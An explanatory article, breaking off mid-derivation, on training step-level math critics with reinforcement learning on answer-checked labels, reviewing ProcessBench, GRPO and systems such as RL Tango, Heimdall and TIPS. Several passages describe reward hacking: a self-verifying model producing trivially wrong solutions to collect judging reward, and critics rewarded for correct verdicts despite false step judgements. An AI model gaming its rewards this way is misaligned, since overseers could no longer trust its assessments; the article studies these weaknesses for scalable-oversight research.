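# Training step-level math critics with reinforcement learning on answer-checked labels

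## What a step-level math critic is and how it is trained and scored

A math critic is a language model that reads a math problem and a worked solution, usually written by another language model, and writes an assessment of the solution. A step-level critic marks each step right or wrong in order, then gives a final yes-or-no judgement. Developers use critics to choose among candidate solutions and to train the models that write them.

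Another, longer-term reason to want critics is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is near or beyond the level at which people can check it. Long solutions to competition problems are already at about that level. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the mistakes in such solutions. Although the annotators didn't have to solve the problems themselves, they became slow and hesitant whenever they were unsure how to solve one. Zheng and colleagues eventually gave them the reference solutions to work from.

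Training a critic also requires someone to know which steps are wrong, but a computer can easily compare a final answer with an answer key. Many groups therefore reward a critic whenever its judgement agrees with that comparison and hope that it also learns to check steps, though researchers disagree about whether it does.

### A flawed solution and its critique

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) includes an example small enough to show all the parts. The problem is to evaluate 0^(5^6431564), which equals 0, but the candidate solution gets 1. Fan and colleagues gave this solution to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, which went through it as follows.

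| Step of the solution | Assessment in the critique | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| 0. The exponent, 5^6431564, is a huge positive integer. | True, and useful context. | 1 (right) |
| 1. Any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, so the expression equals 1. | The rule is true but does not apply: here 0 is the base, not the exponent. | 0 (wrong) |
| 2. The answer is 1. | Rests on step 1, so it is wrong too. | 0 (wrong) |

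The critique is the text the model writes, including its reasoning about the steps. Each 1 or 0 is a step label. People and automatic procedures can also supply step labels for training. The verdict is the critic's final judgement, which can concern the final answer alone or the whole solution, including its reasoning. In this case the final answer is wrong, so the solution fails either way. A false-positive solution reaches the correct final answer through flawed reasoning, so it passes if only the answer is judged but fails if the reasoning is judged too.

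The answer check is separate from the critic and much simpler. It compares the solution's final answer with a reference answer. Here the final answer is 1 and the reference answer is 0, so the entire solution gets the outcome label "wrong". The label does not identify step 1. A verdict-agreement reward gives the critic 1 when its verdict matches the outcome label and 0 otherwise, so the critique above would receive 1.

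### Models that score and models that write

An outcome reward model reads the problem and the solution and outputs one number, roughly the probability that the solution is correct. For the example, it might output 0.1. A process reward model outputs a number for each step, perhaps 0.98, 0.07 and 0.05. Usually, neither model generates text, because the developer has replaced the part of a language model that chooses the next token (a short piece of text, a word or less) with a part that produces scores. Zheng and colleagues built one of their comparison models this way, with a right-or-wrong score at the end of every step.

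A critic can still generate text, so it can work through a step in writing before judging it. One example from Zheng and colleagues asks for an angle n between 0° and 180° whose cosine equals that of 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° and then relies on the claim that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from late 2024, tested the claim with θ = 30°, got values with opposite signs, and rejected the step. A person reading that critique can redo the calculation in a few seconds, but a score of 0.07 alone gives them no calculation to check.

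Zheng and colleagues treated process reward models and critics as two separate families, as did *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). The distinction has since become less clear. A generative process reward model writes its reasoning first and then labels each step, and if it also gives a verdict, it differs little from a step-level critic. Fan and colleagues train a model that is both a process reward model and a critic.

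### Verifiers, human step labels and their cost

Training on answer-checked solutions goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained "verifiers", now called outcome reward models. First they trained a GPT-3 model to write solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time the first model wrote 100 new solutions to each problem, and they took the answer from the solution the verifier scored highest. This procedure is now known as Best-of-N (here with N = 100). It improved results about as much as making the model thirty times larger would have.

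That paper already contains much of the later argument. By default, the verifier updated its probability that the solution was correct after every token. This version learned more slowly than one that scored only the finished solution, but eventually performed better. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that scoring every token encouraged the model to judge the reasoning along the way instead of memorising answers. But a small verifier paired with a large solution-writer also worked surprisingly well, which suggested to them that verifiers might often rely on coarse cues and do little thorough checking. Performance began to fall with more than about 400 candidates per problem, presumably because such a wide search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also noted that solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning are labelled "right" in the training data.

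For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI took the expensive approach of having human annotators label individual steps in model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. They released about 800,000 of these step labels as PRM800K. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) gives the main comparison, between a reward model trained on final results and one trained on steps. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and each reward model selected one. The step-trained model's selections were correct more often at every number of candidates, and its lead widened as that number grew. OpenAI also argued for step rewards on safety grounds, because rewarding outcomes may reinforce reasoning that no person would endorse, whereas rewarding steps acts on the reasoning directly.

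That result suggested that step labels were worth having, but the difficulty of obtaining them has dominated the research since. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for process reward models. ProcessBench shows how much work this annotation can take. Zheng and colleagues had three experts examine each solution, adding a fourth and then a fifth if needed until three gave the same result. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts didn't agree.

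*LeanPRM* (2026) traces how researchers reduced the need for human annotators. Math-Shepherd, from 2023, estimated the quality of a step by completing the solution many times from that point and counting correct final answers (a Monte Carlo step label). OmegaPRM scaled up the same idea a year later with a tree search. In 2025, RL Tango trained a generative process verifier directly on outcome-level rewards, without step labels. This in a sense returns to the label that Cobbe and colleagues used, but the model now writes out its reasoning before it judges. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to collect and scale but do not explain which step caused a failure, while process rewards give denser feedback but are harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified.

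### Copying and trial and error

There are two main ways to train a critic, and both work by changing the model's parameters so that some texts become more probable.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a problem, a solution and a finished critique, and training teaches it to copy the critique by raising the probability of every token in it. This is called critique distillation when a stronger model wrote the critiques. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own critique, a rule scores it, and training makes that critique more or less probable according to the score. This requires a scoring rule, such as the verdict-agreement reward, but no example critiques.

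*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula, in which each token's gradient is multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative, so the model also learns what to avoid. The methods also differ in where the training text comes from. *DeepSeekMath* tested this difference by training a small model only on solutions with correct final answers, taken either from a frozen copy of the starting model or from the current model. The two versions performed about equally well early on, but the one using the current model's solutions did clearly better later, once the model had drifted from its starting point.

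The same paper introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), now the usual reinforcement learning method for this kind of work. A reward of 1 means little if the model would have earned it anyway, so the method needs an estimate of the expected reward. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older standard, trains another network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict it. GRPO instead samples several outputs for the same input and uses their average reward. An output's advantage is its reward minus this average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this compares each output only with others from the same prompt.

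Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of the solution with the zero and the huge exponent. Six end with the verdict that the final answer is wrong, and two that it is right. The outcome label is "wrong", so the eight rewards total 6 and average 0.75.

| Verdict on the final answer | Critiques | Reward | Advantage (reward minus mean) | Advantage after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
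| "wrong" | 6 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| "right" | 2 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

Every token of a critique shares that critique's advantage, so training makes the six a little more probable throughout and the two much less probable. Both of the losing critiques may have assessed step 0 correctly, but those sentences get the same −0.75 as the mistake that followed. If one of the six condemned step 0, passed step 1 and reached "wrong" for a bad reason, it still gets +0.25 on every token. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute this credit assignment problem to the reward arriving only at the end. These errors in credit may average out over many thousands of groups, but only if good checking leads to good verdicts often enough.

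If all eight verdicts agree, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the critic learns nothing from the group, whether the verdicts are right or wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of a unanimous group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single output is correct and G is the size of the group. For groups of eight, this is about 10% when the critic is right 75% of the time on a given solution, and about 66% when it is right 95% of the time, so most of the computation spent on easy cases produces no learning. A critic that guesses would produce a unanimous group less than 1% of the time, so a mixed group does not show that the critiques differ in how well they check the steps.

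The last column of the table shows GRPO in its original form, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, 0.43 here. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that the division biases training, because it weights questions differently according to their difficulty, and the variant known as Dr. GRPO drops it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains the bias with a group that splits seven to one. The standard deviation is then small, and dividing by it inflates the advantages: the lone dissenter goes from −0.875 to about −2.65. That is correct for the dissenter, but it is easy to conclude that lopsided groups then dominate training, and Bay and Yearick's algebra shows otherwise. They multiply the contrast between a group's correct and incorrect outputs by a single number to get the update. With the division, that number is 0.33 for a seven-to-one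 split and 0.50 for an even one; without it, 0.11 and 0.25. The even split counts for more in both versions, and the division only narrows the gap. (Standard GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model, neither of which affects the example.)

### ProcessBench

To test whether a critic can check steps, researchers need solutions in which someone has already located the errors. The usual test is ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team published in December 2024. It contains 3,400 cases: 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions. Some models split a solution into many tiny steps and others into a few long ones, so Zheng and colleagues used another model to standardize the step boundaries before experts saw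 the solutions.

The critic must give the number of the first step that contains an error, or −1 if every step is sound. For the zero-and-exponent solution, the correct output is 1. Errors include false calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. Only the first error counts because later steps are hard to classify. If a solution gets x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then does correct algebra with the 2, people can reasonably disagree about whether the later steps are wrong.

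In each of the four subsets, half the solutions have a correct final answer. The experts labeled more than half of all solutions flawed (2,221, versus 1,179 sound), and the excess over half consists of false-positive solutions.

The score, ProcessBench F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions for which the critic names the correct first error, and the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A critic with 70% on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones gets 2 × 70 × 90 / (70 + 90) = 78.75, slightly under the ordinary average of 80. The gap is much larger for a critic that accepts everything, which has accuracies of 0% and 100%, an average of 50 and an F1 of 0. F1 is also 0 for a critic that recognises every flawed solution as flawed but always places the first error one step too late. A critic can therefore give perfect verdicts on whole solutions and still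 score 0, which makes ProcessBench a fair test for the dispute over verdict-only rewards.

Process reward models score steps but give no verdict, so researchers derive one from the scores. For instance, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and treats a solution with no such step as error-free. Most papers report the unweighted average of the four subset scores as their main result, so the 400 grade-school cases together count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

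In the original 2024 tests, Math-Shepherd's process reward model averaged 31.5, and a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels of PRM800K averaged 56.5. GPT-4o, prompted as a critic without special training, averaged 61.9, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9. In the table that Fan and colleagues published in September 2026, GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude-4.7-Opus scored 79.3, both also prompted without special training. The o1-mini score is still the highest in that table.

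The labels are least reliable on the hardest problems. Among solutions kept in the benchmark, the first three experts agreed on 96% of the error-free ones from GSM8K but only 48% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some error locations may be inaccurate, particularly at olympiad level, and that discarding disputed solutions may have removed some of the most difficult problems. Some of a critic's apparent mistakes on olympiad-level problems may therefore be errors in the labels.

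## How a critic is rewarded for agreeing with the answer check

Training a critic with the verdict-agreement reward requires problems with reference answers, a model that solves them and a model that criticises the solutions. Most groups use the procedure below, though each skips or changes part of it.

### The training procedure

1. Choose math problems that have reference answers.
2. Sample several solutions to each problem from a language model. The answer check gives each solution its outcome label.
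3. Drop every problem whose solutions are all right or all wrong.
4. Keep right and wrong solutions in equal number, or give more weight to whichever kind is scarcer.
5. For each solution, sample a group of critiques from the critic.
6. Extract the verdict from each critique, usually from a fixed place at the end.
7. Reward each critique if its verdict matches the outcome label and, in some versions, if it follows the required format.
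8. Update the critic, for instance with GRPO, and repeat from step 5 with other solutions.

*Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) is an example of the first three steps. Shi and Jin took competition problems from the web and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, write 16 solutions to each. They kept only the summary the model wrote after its long private reasoning, so that the critic would have a short text to read. Some summaries gave the answer in one sentence, which left the critic very few steps to check. They dropped problems whose 16 solutions were all right or all wrong, because a critic can get those verdicts right by judging how hard the problem is. The critic was less accurate when they trained it without this filter.

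For step 4, *RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) weights each solution in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of solutions with the same outcome label. If 90 solutions are wrong and 10 are right, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one. This only partly corrects the imbalance, because the wrong solutions still have three times the total influence of the right ones, down from nine times without the weighting.

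The reward in step 7 is usually some form of

R = 1[v = z] + γ · f

where v is the verdict, z is the outcome label, and the first term is the verdict-agreement reward. The format score is f, and γ sets how much it counts. Zha and colleagues set γ to 0.8. Their format score starts at 1 and drops for each requirement the critique misses, such as a justification for every step or step numbers that match the solution's. A well-formed critique therefore earns 1.8 with the right verdict and 0.8 with the wrong one.

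Other researchers give +1 for a matching verdict and −1 for a mismatch. This makes no difference in the original form of GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

The format term can affect training more than its size suggests. Zha and colleagues sample five critiques per solution. Suppose all five reach the right verdict, but a small formatting slip lowers one critique's reward by 0.1. After division by the standard deviation, that critique's advantage is −2.0, the same as if it had been well formed but had the only wrong verdict in the group. So a group with unanimous verdicts can still change the critic, but the critic learns about formatting from it. Because f depends only on whether each step has a judgement, a false judgement scores as well as a true one.

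### Choices in the design

Papers differ in what they ask the critic to judge. Shi and Jin ask whether the final answer is correct, which is what the outcome label records. *RL Tango* asks about the overall solution and the final answer together. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, tell the critic to answer "false" if any step contains an error. *RL Tango* and *AgentV-RL* still take the label from the answer check, so a critic that follows the prompt loses reward whenever it rejects a flawed solution that has the correct final answer.

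Developers also decide whether the critic sees the reference answer. A critic that saw it could earn its whole verdict reward by comparing it with the solution's final answer, which the answer check already does. None of the four systems in this section shows the critic the reference answer. Reference solutions are more often used to prepare training data, because a model can write better critiques with the solution than without it. *ScalePRM* (2025) contrasts such methods with its own, in which the verifier judges each step using only its own reasoning.

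The critic can be a separate model, or one model can both solve and criticise. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a simple version of the second arrangement. The model earns one reward for solving problems and another for judging its own solutions correctly, and a rule checks each judgement against the outcome label. This avoids running a second model, but it lets the solver make the critic's job easier. *$V_1$* (2026), which uses test cases instead of an answer check, warns that the model can fall into a loop of producing empty or trivially wrong solutions because it can judge them correctly and collect the reward. To prevent this, it trains the judging side only on pairs of solutions in which at least one is correct.

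Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, also train a single model and apply the critique reward only to the critique tokens. This prevents the reward from directly reinforcing solution steps for being easy to judge, although the same parameters still produce both the solutions and the critiques.

Some groups train the critic with supervised learning before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5 criticise solutions sampled for 10,000 problems and kept 5,056 examples, discarding those that were malformed or in which GPT-5's label for the final answer disagreed with the answer check. Zhang and colleagues filtered 15,000 machine-written critiques by the same kind of agreement. Because these critics first learned to copy step judgements from another source, it is harder to attribute their step-checking ability to the verdict reward. RL Tango and Heimdall have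 no supervised stage. RL Tango instead trains its critic for 40 updates before it influences the solver, and Heimdall starts from a model that could already reason at length.

Finally, the critic can be trained on a fixed set of solutions, which needs labelling only once. Alternatively, a solver that is itself improving can supply fresh solutions, so the critic is continually trained on new mistakes. Zha and colleagues compared the two on a small artificial task. The critic's accuracy soon levelled off when they froze the solver, but kept rising when both models learned.

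| System | Critic's starting model | Supervised start | Solutions in reinforcement learning | Reward for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise Think-Critique (Xu and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B parameters | 5,056 solutions with GPT-5 critiques | Fresh, written by the critic itself | 1 or 0 |
| RL Tango (Zha and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, base version | None | Fresh, from a 7B solver in training, on a pool of 455,000 problems | 1 or 0 |
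| Heimdall (Shi and Jin) | A reasoning model | None | Fixed, 16 per problem | +1 or −1 |
| AgentV-RL (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | 15,000 critiques | Fixed, 50,000 samples | +1 or −1 |

### Two systems with step-level measurements

In Stepwise Think-Critique, the model pauses after each step of its own reasoning to critique it with a short justification and a label of 1 or 0. Each step ends at a blank line, and a typical solution has about 250 steps. Only the last label, the one on the final answer, determines the critique reward.

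Xu and colleagues tested whether the other labels improve anyway. They compared the model after its supervised start, after reinforcement learning without the critique reward, and after reinforcement learning with it. These are averages over five math benchmarks, in percent:

| Version | Right final answers accepted | Wrong final answers caught | F1, answers | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | F1, steps |
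|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start only | 98.8 | 11.4 | 20.0 | 94.3 | 31.1 | 45.9 |
| Without critique reward | 95.7 | 21.2 | 34.3 | 93.9 | 31.6 | 46.4 |
| With critique reward | 89.8 | 42.6 | 56.1 | 85.1 | 57.3 | 67.4 |

The last two rows are the important comparison, because both versions had the same supervised start. Although the reward was based only on final answers, the share of wrong steps that the model caught rose from 31.6% to 57.3%. Part of this rise could come from the model rejecting steps more readily, since it also rejected more right steps. But if it had changed some of its "right" labels to "wrong" at random until it accepted 85.1% of right steps, it would have caught only about 38% of the wrong ones, so it must also have become better at telling wrong steps from right ones.

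The measurements have weak points. The step labels come from GPT-5-mini because no human labels exist for these solutions. On problems from AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, GPT-5-mini labeled 19.2% of steps wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger judge, labeled only 10.1% wrong. The critic's F1 was nearly the same with either judge (71.0 and 71.4), so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the gain. For final answers, Xu and colleagues could extract a label from only 78% of the solutions on average, and they left out the rest. They also trained with a single random seed. They tried ProcessBench, but the 1.5B model was too small to give error positions reliably in the required format. The step F1 here covers every step, so it isn't comparable with ProcessBench F1.

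The critiques also did little for the solver. The model solved 48.4% of problems on the first attempt while writing critiques and 48.5% with critiques switched off. Using the step labels as an extra reward for the solver raised first-attempt accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 0.5 points.

Zha and colleagues had more success with that idea in RL Tango, which updates the solver three times for each critic update. The solver's reward combines the answer check with the critic's step labels, each worth +1/K or −1/K in a solution with K steps. With GRPO, the weight on the step labels decays from 0.1 to 0.001 to give the solver less chance to exploit the critic's mistakes. After 200 updates, the solver averaged 46.1% on five competition-level benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a solver trained on the answer check alone.

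Zha and colleagues also measured the critic's step-level accuracy on ProcessBench. Its F1 averaged 43.9, which they report as the best result among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained without step labels. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted as a critic, averaged 32.6. The RL Tango critic started from the base version of that model, so the 11-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Their comparison leaves out the model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels in 2024, which averaged 56.5.

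Zha and colleagues tracked the critic's step accuracy during training on a task where the solver takes the last letter of each word in a list and joins the letters together, because a program can label every step. The critic's accuracy on steps rose along with its accuracy on verdicts, although only the verdicts and the format earned reward. This task is about the most favourable one could choose, because one wrong letter makes the final string wrong. A solver can hardly reach the right answer through a flawed step, so the outcome label almost always shows whether the solution contains an error. In real math problems, a correct final answer is weaker evidence that every step is correct.

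### Two systems without a step-level benchmark

Heimdall has the highest verdict accuracy of the four. Shi and Jin trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization, and its accuracy on solutions to the AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, while its critiques grew longer. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 80.9% on the same solutions. AIME 2025 is the fairer test because Shi and Jin used AIME 2024 to choose which version of the critic to keep. A majority vote over many critiques of each solution reached about 96% on AIME 2025. The critic was also about 90% accurate on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which supplied its training data.

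This accuracy helped in choosing among solutions. The solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored 54.2% on AIME 2025 by itself. Shi and Jin sampled many solutions, had Heimdall judge each one several times, and chose the answer with the best average verdict after penalizing answers that few solutions had reached. This raised the score to 70.0% with 16 times the computation and to 83.3% with more.

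None of these numbers measures how often Heimdall is right about a step. The nearest thing to a step-level test is a small trial on olympiad proofs, which have no final answer to check. Shi and Jin changed the prompt to ask whether each proof step was correct, and experts reviewed the results. Heimdall judged 9 of 10 proofs correctly. It accepted both sound proofs and found problems in 7 of the 8 flawed ones. A critic that rejected every proof would have scored 8 out of 10, so the trial is encouraging mainly because Heimdall accepted the two sound ones.

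In AgentV-RL, the critic follows a fixed three-stage routine. In the planning stage, it breaks the solution into points to check. In the validation stage, it works through them and can run Python code up to three times. It then reviews its findings and gives a verdict. Zhang and colleagues train one model to do this both forward, from the premises to the conclusion, and backward, from the conclusion to the conditions it needs. They exclude the Python output from the training loss so that the critic doesn't learn to imitate an interpreter.

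The math evaluation measures how much the critic helps another model. In Best-of-N with 128 candidates on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, 79.0% of the solutions it selected were correct. Qwen3-4B, the model the critic was trained from, reached 72.4% when prompted to judge the same candidates. It is a better baseline than the outcome reward model behind the 25.2-point lead emphasized in the abstract. Compared with Qwen3-4B, the routine, the tools and the training together added 6.6 points. The trained critic still reached 77.4% without Python, so most of the gain doesn't depend on running code. Some of it may come from extra computation, since the full two-direction check uses about 8,300 tokens per solution and the untrained model about 2,600.

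Zhang and colleagues also had the solver revise its answers after reading the critiques. After one round of revision, it scored 84.2% on MATH500, compared with 80.0% when the untrained Qwen3-4B wrote the critiques. They report verdict accuracy only outside math, on programming problems (70.9%) and questions that require combining facts from several documents (66.0%). The validation stage produces a judgement on each point in the plan, but they do not report how many of those judgements are correct.

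### What the reward leaves unsupervised

In all four systems, everything the critic writes before its verdict can be false without directly lowering its reward. The format score in RL Tango requires 17 judgements for a solution with 17 steps, but it doesn't depend on what those judgements are. Even a critique that marks every step right and then declares the solution wrong earns full reward if the final answer is wrong.

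Zha and colleagues print an example with 17 steps. The problem is to count the integers n for which the square root of (log n² − (log n)²)/(log n − 3) is real, with logarithms to base 10. The correct answer is 901: n = 1 and every integer from 100 to 999. The solution gets 1000, and the critique ends with the verdict "incorrect", so the critique earns the full reward for its verdict.

The solution's first real mistake is in step 12, which treats the fraction as positive when log n is between 0 and 1, where it is negative. The critique first objects to step 11, which only lists the intervals of log n to examine. The critique misreads them as intervals of n and objects that no integer lies between 0 and 1. It rejects step 12 for the same reason and never mentions the sign. It then correctly identifies sign errors in steps 14 and 15. Its final recount of the integers excludes n = 1, misses n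 = 100 and gives 899.

On ProcessBench this critique would count as a failure, because it puts the first error at step 11 instead of step 12. The verdict-agreement reward still gives it a 1, the same as a critique that identified the right step and corrected the sign.

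## The case that judging answers teaches a critic to check steps

The critique that ended with a recount of 899 was rewarded despite faulty checking, but verdict-only rewards can still favor careful checking on average. Suppose critiques that check the steps carefully reach the right verdict on the final answer 90% of the time, and careless ones 60% of the time. In a large group with equal numbers of both, the mean reward is 0.75, so careful critiques have an average advantage of +0.15 and careless ones −0.15. Many careless critiques still benefit from a lucky verdict, but over many groups, training makes careful checking more common without step labels.

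Fan and colleagues take this argument furthest with TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), a training method they published in September 2026. They support the argument with a theorem and with ProcessBench scores much higher than the 43.9 that RL Tango reached in 2025.

### How TIPS trains a critic

In TIPS, the critic reads a solution with numbered paragraphs, each treated as a step. It first writes out its reasoning, which Fan and colleagues call the thought, then gives a step label for every paragraph and finally a verdict on the final answer. Fan and colleagues use only the verdict-agreement reward, with no format score, so the step labels are not rewarded directly. But GRPO credits a critique as a whole, so a correct verdict also reinforces the thought and step labels that came before it.

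The critic is prompted to judge the solution paragraph by paragraph, find where the reasoning first becomes invalid, and mark a later paragraph wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake. Because the critic starts with this instruction and some ability to follow it, the reward only has to make its checks more accurate.

Fan and colleagues trained two open models with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, on 3,200 solutions to problems from the MATH training set. The Thinking version reasons at length before it answers. They went through the solutions once, in 100 batches of 32. The table compares the results with other models' scores on ProcessBench. SCAN is a method for cleaning up noisy Monte Carlo step labels, and GenPRM-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B are much larger process reward models.

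| Model | Source of its training labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct after TIPS | Answer check | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking after TIPS | Answer check | 85.2 |
| SCAN, from Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Monte Carlo | 61.7 |
| GenPRM-32B | Monte Carlo and a stronger model | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and a stronger model | 78.3 |
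| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

These are large gains from little data. The Thinking version scored within three points of o1-mini and above every other trained model in the comparison. F1 also rose for models from the Llama, SmolLM and DeepSeek-distilled families. In one weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, F1 later fell while the verdicts kept improving. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve problems instead of criticise solutions did not raise its F1.

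The Thinking version's 24.9-point gain may overstate how much it learned about checking. Before training, it scored 52.1 on grade-school problems but 70.1 on competition problems from MATH. A model that can check the harder solutions should be able to check the easier ones, so something else probably lowered its grade-school score, perhaps the output format or a tendency to flag trivial omissions as errors. The Instruct version's 13.9-point gain is the safer estimate because its scores before training show no anomaly that large.

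Fan and colleagues also report that verdict accuracy and step-level scores rose together during training, with correlations between 0.78 and 1.00. This is weak evidence by itself, because any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate.

### What happens without the written reasoning

To test whether the reasoning matters, Fan and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B-Instruct to output the step labels and the verdict without reasoning first, then trained it with the same reward.

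| Measure | With written reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1 before training | 63.8 | 47.5 |
| Gain in ProcessBench F1 | 13.9 | 0.7 |
| Gain in verdict accuracy | 17.6 | −5.6 |
| Average output length (tokens) | 1,829 | 48 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.31 | 0.002 |

Written reasoning added about 16 points even before training, and almost all the improvement from training depended on it too. Fan and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is essential because it gives reinforcement learning something to improve.

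But the experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the label-only critic never learned to give better verdicts (its verdict accuracy fell by 5.6 points). We therefore can't tell whether a critic that did learn good verdicts without writing would also have learned to locate errors. Entropy measures how much the sampled outputs vary. At an entropy of 0.002, most of the outputs in a group will be identical, and the critic learns nothing from such a group. The experiment does show that this training method needs varied outputs and that writing supplies the variation.

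### Whether the explanations are right

ProcessBench F1 depends only on the step number, so a critic could name the right step for a bad reason. Fan and colleagues had two annotators with doctoral-level training read the output of the TIPS-trained Instruct model on 60 ProcessBench solutions, 15 from each subset. The critic located the first error correctly in 47 of them, and in 38 of those (63% of the full sample) it also explained the error accurately. In the other nine, it named the right step but misdescribed the error.

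With 60 cases, the margin of error on that 63% is about 12 points either way. Fan and colleagues give no matching figure for the untrained model, so the check gives some evidence of how good the explanations are after training, but not of whether training improved them. It does rule out the most serious concern, that the critic merely guesses positions, because a guesser would rarely also explain the mistake accurately.

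Misplacing 13 of 60 errors still matters to anyone who builds on the step labels. *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic only on agreement with the outcome label and uses its critiques to tell a solver where a failed solution went wrong. Because the critic may flag the wrong step, *STRIDE* has the solver try again from every step up to the flagged one. It rewards only the resulting final answers, not the critic's step labels, because rewards based on those labels are hard to align with the true outcome.

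### Weaker gains on agent tasks

If good verdicts depend on good step-checking, training a critic to judge answers should improve its step-checking less on tasks where individual steps have less to do with the outcome. Fan and colleagues tested this on agent tasks, in which a model searches the web to answer questions, calls software functions or serves a simulated customer. They trained on 2,905 records of such work and tested on AgentProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong action.

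| Starting model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 41.5 | 46.0 |

Every average rose, but only by 2.5 to 5.4 points, and the results varied widely. The 8B model's accuracy rose by 17.2 points on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, but fell by 3.2 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. These gains aren't directly comparable with those in math because they are in first-error accuracy instead of F1. Fan and colleagues make a fairer comparison by dividing the step-level gain by the gain in verdict accuracy, and that ratio is also lower for agents than for math.

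They attribute the difference to the way agents fail. An agent can fail without taking any clearly wrong action, for example by never looking up a fact it needs or by spending its time on a fruitless search. A critic can therefore learn to predict failure without finding a wrong step. The pattern fits the theory, although the agent tasks differ from math in many other ways.

### An information bound and what it guarantees

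Fan and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that the thought must contain information about the steps. It uses these quantities:

- R is what the model's internal representation captures about the problem and the solution before it starts writing (not the reward).
- Z is the thought.
- Y is the full set of true step labels.
- D is the outcome label, right or wrong.
- P_e is the probability that the verdict disagrees with D.
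- H(D|R) is the uncertainty about D that remains for someone who knows R, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit.
- H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability P_e.
- I(Z;Y|R) is the information that Z provides about Y beyond what R already provides.

The derivation has two parts. By definition, the information that the thought provides about the outcome label is the uncertainty it removes:

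I(Z;D|R) = H(D|R) − H(D|R,Z)

The critic's verdict follows from R and Z together. Someone who knows both therefore also knows the verdict, and can't be more uncertain about D than someone who knows the verdict alone. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the uncertainty given the verdict to H_b(P_e). So

I(Z;D|R) ≥ H(D|R) − H_b(P_e)

The remaining part connects the outcome label to the step labels. One can add up the information that Z provides about Y and D in either order, and the total is the same:

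I(Z;Y|R) + I(Z;D|Y,R) = I(Z;D|R) + I(Z;Y|D,R)

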